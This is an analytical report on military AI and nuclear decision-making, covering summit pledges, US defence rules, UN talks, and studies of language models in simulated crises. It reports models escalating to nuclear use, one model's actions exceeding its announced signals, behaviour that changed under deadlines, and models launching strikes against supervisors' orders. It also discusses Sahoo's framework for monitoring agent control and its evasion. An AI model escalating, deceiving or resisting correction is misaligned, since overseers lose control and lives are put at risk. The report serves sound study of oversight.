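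Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", and "major" has no agreed meaning. Bessent's account is the only evidence for this more specific promise, since the Chinese state agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

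On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

American law could become stricter than any of these statements. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The launch ban would therefore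 still allow the military to use AI to help choose targets and to warn the president that an attack was under way.

The draft stalled in the Senate. A vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the House passed its own version by 219 to 206 eight days later, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text before it could become law. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress still urged Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong limits in that text.

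### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tried to find out what advice AI might give by having language models play national leaders. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries. Over 14 turns, it chose from 27 actions ranging from talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

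Rivera and colleagues tested five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five showed statistically significant initial escalation, which was sometimes sudden. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear attack.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, ran a more demanding test. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

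On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They picked from 30 options, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions of the options, without numbers or ranks. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that the change was unintended.

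Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The models crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 32 of 42 appearances. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest action they took, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of choices.

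All-out war was much rarer. According to the main text of Payne's paper, Gemini chose it once, and both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents that turned a lesser nuclear action into the maximum. But according to three of its footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. If the main text is right, there was one deliberate choice in 42 appearances. That is too few to estimate the rate for these games, which could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 13%.

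The most useful result for anyone testing an AI adviser is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. With one, it crossed the threshold in all eight appearances and won six of its eight games against the other models. An official who had tested it only without time pressure would have thought it cautious. Payne notes that deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the change.

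Claude Sonnet 4's signals also became less reliable as the stakes rose. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at high levels, they went further than it had announced 60% of the time. A good record in minor incidents was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a nuclear crisis.

Games like these can show that a model can produce a certain kind of reasoning and that its restraint in one setting may not survive in another, but not how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The models may treat the situation as a game to win, and the scenarios gave them roles, rivals and ways to lose. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison, though he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The games also provide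 little evidence about advice, because the models made the decisions themselves, with no president to reject them.

Instructions also matter. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported that two simple changes that any user could make substantially reduced escalation in an earlier wargame. This suggests that aggression is not a fixed trait of language models. But other changes could make a model more aggressive, and an officer in a crisis may not know which kind the model has received.

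### People who can refuse

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* treats Petrov's report as an act of disobedience in a system that favoured protocol and efficiency, and asks whether military AI systems can permit people to disobey in this way. It suggests that perhaps nobody should build a system that is too dangerous to allow disobedience.

Petrov's job was to judge whether the warning was valid, so "disobedience" is not quite the right word for what he did, though he did depart from procedure. He thought his civilian education had helped. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues, by contrast, were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. Armed forces do not reliably keep people like him. The US Air Force removed Major Harold Hering from missile duty in the 1970s after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

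A general freedom to disobey would be dangerous, because an officer could also use it to launch without orders. Nuclear forces try to let crews disobey only by refusing to launch. Codes prevent a crew from firing without permission, but no code can make a crew turn its keys. Machines need the same asymmetry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 language models, some of which disobeyed in the opposite way from Petrov, launching simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

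Refusal gives more protection at some stages than at others. An American Minuteman squadron has five launch centres, and commands from any two can fire its missiles. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, at least two would still comply 81% of the time. Even with an 80% chance of refusal, the launch would go ahead 26% of the time. The designers wanted the force to work even after losing most of its crews in an attack, and the same design makes it hard for crews to stop a bad order.

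At the warning stage, one sceptical officer can stop a false alarm from reaching the leadership as a confirmed attack. The same officer could also dismiss a real attack, but a country with submarines at sea could still retaliate. Refusal is therefore most valuable during warning and assessment, where official promises restrict AI least. A future officer in Petrov's position would need enough time to examine some data that has not passed through the AI system.

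## American rules on autonomous weapons and AI agents in targeting

American policy on conventional weapons is looser than the promises about nuclear ones. No rule requires a person to approve each conventional strike, and none bans autonomous weapons. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding.

In 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, announced a network of AI agents for commanders, and began setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Much of this concerns software that helps people choose targets, and the directive covers such software poorly.

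### What Directive 3000.09 asks of a weapon

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, has published an annotated guide to the new version. In the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core of the policy "remains unchanged". Human Rights Watch agreed that the revision was not radical and therefore called it an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks.

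The central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is weaker than it sounds. A 2018 government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. People must use judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the weapon may then operate by itself.

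According to the primer, the policy neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires people to control them manually, though news reports have often claimed otherwise. In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that the requirement "does not mean that such systems are operating with a human in the loop". For example, a commander might send drones into a valley for an hour to attack any tank they find. The commander would have judged the valley, the hour and the target type acceptable, but nobody would approve the individual attacks. The directive could permit this if the weapon passed its reviews.

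The directive also sets design requirements. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request input from an operator. It must resist tampering, and operators must be able to understand what it will do and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Designers must minimise failures, but the directive defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It therefore accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target so that the weapon remains useful.

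### The senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval on top of the normal process for buying weapons. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

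At the first review, the officials check the design, the test plans, the risk to anything that is not a target, and a preliminary legal opinion. At the second, they want evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions, that operators are adequately trained, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that someone will monitor it in service. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

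Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, provided they select equipment and not people as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction on targets
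- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some jammers

Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the second exemption, and the Ukrainian drones whose pilots lock on to a target would fit the first. Under the directive, an operator can select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but a general class or type of target does not count. So an American drone that flew to an area and picked any fuel tank it recognised would need the review.

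The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver, report changes to the directive within 30 days, and report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any such weapons.

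The review also often takes place years before a commander uses the weapon. It determines whether a type of weapon is acceptable and covers little of the information on which the commander will rely. The directive classifies a weapon system as semi-autonomous even if it finds, identifies and ranks potential targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. Separate software that does the same work for a headquarters may not count as a weapon system, in which case the directive doesn't apply to it.

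### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

That kind of software is the subject of a new chapter in the American doctrine for joint targeting, the official procedures for deciding what the armed forces fire at. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the unpublished text and reported on it in June.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It envisages a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It adds, in a single sentence, that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

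However, the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area.

The revision also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. The revision appeared a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg News could not establish whether the new text reflected lessons from the war in Iran, and the Joint Staff said the update resulted from several years of work.

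### A presidential order and a network of agents

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year. According to AP, it also directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governing AI cautiously to adopting it quickly.

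The 90 days ended on 3 September. A search of later news reports found no new directive. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did the targeting doctrine, but the 2023 text is the latest known version.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum also requires companies and other bodies to get prior approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI system on which American forces depend. This stops a supplier from shutting down a system in the middle of an operation. It also rules out one kind of outside check on the military's use of AI, which was an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

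Later in June the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders information faster and keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. The plan had been public since January, when the department's AI strategy promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). A few days after the strategy appeared, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let officers direct many uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

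### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the command that would build and supply autonomous systems for all the services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A small team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. The team's memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, contains this timetable:

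| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on powers over purchasing and other matters |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operating capability |

The command may need new legislation. Vincent reports that creating one requires a statute, but National Law Review argues that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It distinguishes the command from the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants for it, which may well need a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers.

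The published plans cover buying drones, training operators and moving money, and don't change how much judgment a person must exercise over a strike. But if the command succeeds, it will produce far more autonomous weapons, in more versions. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review whenever a version differs substantially from the approved one, so the same few officials would have to review many more weapons, or more of those weapons would have to fit the exemptions. The Army already wants to field autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028.

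### Is a human always in the loop?

When Bloomberg News asked about the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The other texts promise less:

| Text | Status | The part for people |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Binding policy on weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
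| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Official procedure | Start actions now, monitor AI that starts them later, possibly neither |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Order to departments | AI must respect the chain of command |
| Pentagon statement, June 2026 | Reply to a reporter | In the loop for "critical" decisions |

The statement doesn't contradict the doctrine outright, because it describes the present and the doctrine looks ahead. Both say that people are in the loop today. But the directive doesn't require the practice that the statement describes, so officials could end it without breaking the rule. The statement's accuracy also depends on what counts as "critical" and what counts as AI. Patriot can choose and engage targets automatically, but it follows fixed rules that an official might not call AI.

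The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects after deployment.

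Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the answers can't show how common these problems are. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. But Directive 3000.09 makes monitoring a condition for fielding a weapon that needs senior review, and it ties the use of AI in weapons to the department's responsible AI policy. The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

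### The argument from competition

The doctrine's case for fully autonomous systems is that a side that waits for people to decide will lose to one that doesn't. Officials have made a similar argument about weapons for years. The Congressional Research Service reports that they have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The argument holds only if rivals will remove people from their decisions, human approval causes the delay that matters, the faster machine is accurate enough, and there is no safer way to save the time.

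Human approval may be only a small part of the delay. Suppose a strike on a mobile missile launcher takes 45 minutes:

| Step | With human analysts | With automated analysis | With no human approval either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the launcher | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Combine reports and identify it | 30 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Officer approves | 3 min | 3 min | none |
| Weapon flies to the target | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
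| Total | 45 min | 16 min | 13 min |

Automating the analysis saves 29 minutes, and removing the officer saves three more. In this case a country could get about 90% of the time savings and still have a person approve the strike. In air defence, however, an officer who needs 30 seconds uses up half of a one-minute warning. The directive already exempts the defensive weapons for which the case for removing the officer to save time is strongest.

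The number of targets can be a bigger problem than delay. An officer who needs three minutes per target can review 20 an hour. If the software proposes 200 an hour, the headquarters needs ten officers, or one who spends 18 seconds on each target. More staff would solve this, at a cost, but a commander in a hurry may settle for the 18 seconds. A person would still review every target, but with little time to find a mistake.

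The war in Ukraine partly supports the argument. According to an estimate in The Straits Times, drones have caused about 70% of Russian casualties, but people still chose most of the targets. The advantage came from using cheap weapons in large numbers. Ukrainian engineers who gave drones more autonomy did so mainly because of jamming, not because of the time a pilot takes to decide.

The premise about accuracy matters because errors can outweigh speed. Suppose that removing human approval gives a country an advantage worth 3 over a rival that keeps it, and costs the rival 3. If both remove it, neither gains an advantage. Suppose also that the machine's mistakes cost any country that removes approval 1. The payoffs to one country are then:

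| | Rival keeps approval | Rival removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 0 | -3 |
| Remove approval | +2 | -1 |

The country does better by removing approval, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both remove approval and end up with -1 when they could have had 0. If mistakes subtract 4 instead of 1, the bottom row becomes -1 and -4, and keeping approval is better in both columns. The argument from competition therefore holds only if the advantage of speed is larger than the harm from the extra mistakes, and no public evidence compares the two for American targeting.

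When speed is worth more, the table supports an agreement as much as automation, since both countries would gain from mutual restraint. The obstacle is verifying compliance, because an approval step can be a software setting that a country could switch off on the first day of a war.

The American government has also made a humanitarian argument for autonomy, which does not depend on rivals. In a 2018 paper, it claimed that identifying targets automatically could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. That may be true of particular weapons. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets, but told a conference that people must first be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported.

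### Do AI agents leave any judgment to people?

The launcher example assumes that the officer's three minutes still matter once a machine has done the analysis. Davidovic (2026), an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that with some AI agents they do not. She discusses agents based on language models that manage a battle or do data fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture.

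Her example of the work is Lattice, a command platform from the American company Anduril that connects thousands of sensors and weapons. She stresses that there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it, and that outsiders don't know how far armed forces have got with such agents. She expects the agents to spread because they can do things older software cannot. For example, a commander could tell an agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask which one. The agent could detect that three cameras had each caught a bit of blue matching the hostage's clothes.

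Four features make this possible, and in her view each takes a decision away from people:

| Feature | What the agent can do | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another drone to look again without asking an officer | When a person should be consulted |
| Interpretation | Reconcile a video, a patrol report and an intercepted request for fuel | What the evidence means |
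| Goal-directedness | Turn "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller tasks and reorder them | What the order means in practice |
| Dynamic memory | Raise a threat rating because a similar pattern once preceded an ambush | Which past events count |

Older systems request human input at points that engineers fixed in advance, such as a confidence level, but a language-model agent can decide when to request it. Davidovic argues that even if the agent's code contains a rule for when to do so, the model still has to interpret that rule.

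Her main argument starts from the premise that human judgment is worth requiring only if it helps explain and justify what happened. She then argues that the choice of one target over another depends mostly on the mission's purpose and on how the data was combined. If agents interpret the purpose and combine the data, the judgment of the person who approves the strike explains very little.

One objection she considers is that people already exercised judgment when they designed and tested the agent. She replies that because the agent's plans and memory change, the result is too far from anything the designers intended. Another is that people can oversee the agent as it works. She doubts that anyone could follow so many decisions in real time without a second AI system, which would also have to interpret what it detected.

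The third objection is that a person still makes the final decision. In reply, Davidovic compares this to a case where a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene of a murder and owns the kind of gun used, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. She made the decision, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake.

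This comparison is persuasive, but it also suggests the best reply. Generals have always relied on staff officers to select evidence for them, and few people conclude that this makes a general's judgment empty. Courts deal with the dishonest police officer by requiring the police to disclose evidence that helps the accused. An armed force could make a similar rule for agents. The person who approves a strike needs access to the evidence the agent left out, and whether they have it depends on how the system is designed.

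The機 method used to check what an agent leaves out makes a large difference. Suppose an agent leaves out 1,000 reports about a target, and one of them mentions civilians in the building. An officer who has time to read 20 of them, chosen at random, has a 2% chance of finding it. If a separate program detects 90% of reports that mention civilians and forwards them to the officer, the chance rises to 90%. Targeting experts have suggested a similar check to Bloomberg News, in which software would compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person.

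A commander can also question a staff officer and hold that officer responsible, but can't do either in the same way with an agent. Davidovic's argument is therefore strong against a system in which an officer sees only the agent's summary, but weaker against one with fixed rules outside the language model. She recommends such rules, along with better testing and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome. She considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and thinks that insisting on a human signature distracts from measures that might work.

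### A score for the quality of control

Sahoo starts from a similar worry but tries to measure control during a mission. *The Controllability Trap* lists six ways in which people can lose control of military agents, each with its own measure:

| Failure | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the officer who gave it | Agreement between intended and actual meaning |
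| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does | Actual change divided by intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator | Largest gap between their levels of confidence |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small authorised steps add up to something nobody can undo | Share left of a budget for irreversible actions |
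| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | Time since the last confirmed status report |
| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to one another until people lose control of the group | Share of agents that respond and behave as ordered |

The framework converts each measure to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means full control. The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

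CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Using the lowest of the six scores prevents good results on five measures from hiding a failure on the sixth. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8, people check more often. From 0.4 to 0.6, the agents may take only actions that can be undone. From 0.2 to 0.4, they may only protect themselves and hold position, with permission for each action. Below 0.2, they go to a safe state, for example by returning to base. A system outside the agents enforces these limits by removing their tools, so they cannot reason their way around them.

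The system also checks whether agents still obey by sending them small, harmless commands that look like ordinary ones, such as an order to turn a secondary sensor slightly. An agent that starts to ignore these commands may later ignore an important one.

In Sahoo's example of the eight surveillance drones, the score starts at 0.92. It falls to 0.64 after 23 minutes, when three drones treat the enemy's false target as real, and to 0.58 at 28 minutes, when one drone makes only 40% of the change its commander ordered. The commander then resets the drone's beliefs about the false target, and by 45 minutes the score has risen to 0.86.

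However, the paper's arithmetic is inconsistent. It divides the disobedient drone's 0.4 by a target of 0.6, which gives 0.67, but leaves the ratios at the start of the mission (0.92) and after the reset (0.88) undivided. If it had also left the 0.4 undivided, the overall score would have been 0.40, on the border of the level at which drones must hold position.

The budget for irreversible actions has a similar problem. Each drone has a budget of 5 and must stop and ask for a new authorisation when it has used it all. But the fraction left also affects the overall score. Once a drone has used more than 2, that fraction is below 0.6 and the drone may take only reversible actions. A commander who sets a budget of 5 has in effect granted 2, and the rule about stopping at 5 never applies. Engineers could fix both faults, but they would have to do so before anyone trusted the thresholds. Sahoo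 acknowledges that the measures need calibration and reports no test on real agents.

A more serious objection is that the measure of belief treats agreement between the operator and the agent as a sign of control. Suppose an agent wrongly rates a vehicle as 95% likely to be hostile, and a tired operator accepts the figure without checking. The gap between their estimates is zero, so the measure shows full control, although automation bias has led the operator to defer to the agent. Now suppose the agent correctly reports 90% and the operator wrongly believes 20%. The gap is 0.7, the measure falls to 0.3, and the drones have to hold position just when the agent's estimate could correct the operator's mistake.

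The measure would be more informative if it also recorded who turned out to be right in earlier disagreements and whether the operator looked at any independent evidence. Otherwise, the operator can most easily keep the score high by agreeing with the agent.

An enemy could also use false data to lower the score, which would cause the safeguards to take away the drones' autonomy. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests varying the thresholds at random and keeping them secret. This would make the attack harder, but a commander under attack would still have a reason to switch the safeguards off, which is the pressure behind the argument from competition.

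The measures also differ in how much interpretation they need. Someone or something has to judge whether an agent understood an order as its commander meant it. In a fast battle, another AI system would probably do this, as Davidovic predicts. Sahoo also suggests studying whether AI could do the routine monitoring. By contrast, ordinary software can count the minutes since the last status report, or subtract from a budget using a list of actions that people scored before the mission. Those limits hold however the agent interprets its orders, as long as it cannot change the list.

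## The UN talks and the demand for meaningful human control

A commander could use a score like Sahoo's to notice that human control is weakening, but governments still have to decide how much control is enough. They have argued about this for more than a decade at UN talks in Geneva, where many want a standard of meaningful human control.

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it criticised British policy on autonomous weapons and called for such control over individual attacks. The group is named after the article of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. It used the word "meaningful" to exclude cases where a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what they are attacking, as Hawley's "warm body" at the Patriot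 console would.

In 2014 states began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Many delegations adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", but they never agreed on a definition.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known definition comes from two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, published in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. They adapted this into two conditions for machines:

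- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a useful test of the demand for meaningful human control. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark told a British parliamentary committee that it circles over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It needs no link to an operator, but it can operate only for a set time and within a set area.

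A commander might use a Harpy to clear a path for aircraft, but anyone standing near the radar would be a reason not to. The Harpy responds only to the radar's signal. If a family stops beside the radar, the commander would want to call off the attack, but the weapon apparently cannot detect them and the operator may be unable to stop it. This matters much less over an empty hillside, where little could happen to change the commander's mind.

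Tracing depends on what people know. Suppose that nobody except the commander understands both the weapon and the place where it will hunt. The two conditions can then come apart:

| | Commander trained on the Harpy | Commander told only that it "finds radars" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty hillside | Tracking and tracing | Tracking only |
| Town | Tracing only | Neither |

The trained commander who launches over a town is fully responsible for any deaths, but still does not have meaningful control of the weapon.

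Neither condition requires a person to approve or watch the attack. A munition that could recognise people near a radar and break off would be more autonomous than the Harpy and would also track its commander's reasons better. On this account, extra autonomy can increase human control. The tracing condition is likely to be harder to meet, however, because fewer people will understand the more complicated software.

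Enemark's own test is stricter. He lists five signs of meaningful control: people perform the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, they have time to override the machine, they do not trust it too much, someone can fairly be blamed for wrongdoing, and the system is designed to ensure all this. The Harpy lacks the first two even over the hillside. Enemark also argues that control means less if an operator can hand target selection to the machine by flicking a switch. By that standard, Patriot's automatic mode weakens human control even when the crew leaves it off.

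### British, NATO and 42-state wording

Governments have mostly avoided such detail. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares the phrases they use. British military rules from 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight", and the wider British policy refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. At the Geneva talks in September 2025, 42 states jointly called for meaningful human control without a qualifier such as "appropriate".

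The same law of war applies under all the formulas, and it requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The Cove therefore calls the formulas "siblings", but they differ in what they imply about procedures, training and records.

In The Cove's example, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI model recommends with a confidence of 0.94, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. Under NATO's wording, the commander could say that an identifiable person took as much care as the situation allowed. Britain could add that a short review was appropriate to the context because the target was about to move. The 42 states' wording would make it harder to use urgency as an excuse, because control is not meaningful if the commander had no real chance to find a mistake, whatever the reason for the hurry.

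That advantage is smaller than it looks, because a government could still declare 90 seconds meaningful. The wording matters less than whether anybody independent can examine the decision. The Cove adds that, in practice, Australian commanders working with allies follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool, so software engineers may set the standard before diplomats do.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons chose a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). Delegates spent part of their September 2025 session debating what it meant (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements*, 2025).

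The group's task was to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the words of the mandate quoted in Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, a United Nations transcript records. American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising the text, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed:

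- the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
- a provision on ethical considerations
- a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack

Human Rights Watch found that the final report also dropped explainability and traceability, which help investigators work out how a system chose a target and who is responsible.

The report still states that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but the deleted provisions would have spelled out much of what those words mean. For example, the tracing condition is harder to meet without traceability. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey then stated for the record that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

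### A treaty in two parts

The states and campaigners who want a treaty mostly agree that it should prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate the treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reported that by August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text.

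The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people directly. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also recommended limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks and air-defence radars. A bridge or a fuel depot can also become a lawful target, but only because of its location or how an army uses it, which would be much harder for a machine to determine. The ICRC has also proposed human supervision of these weapons and limits on where, for how long and on what scale armed forces use them.

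Applied to weapons like those in Iraq and Ukraine, these proposals would probably work as follows, assuming that each weapon is predictable enough:

| Weapon | Targets people directly? | Military objective by nature? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition that attacks air-defence radars | No | Yes | Allowed within limits |
| Patriot firing automatically at missiles | No | Yes | Allowed within limits |
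| Drone that picks out propane tanks at a petrol station | No | No | Not allowed |
| Drone that hunts soldiers | Yes | Does not matter | Prohibited |

Unpredictability is the more difficult criterion. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. If that alone made a weapon too unpredictable, the treaty would prohibit all autonomous weapons. The criterion depends on whether the commander could accept every likely result. Suppose a Harpy searches an area where the only radars are three military ones. The commander doesn't know which one it will hit, but any of them would be acceptable. If the area instead has nine military radars and one at a civilian airport, and the weapon can't tell them apart and is equally likely to attack any of them, there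 is a 10% chance that it will attack the airport.

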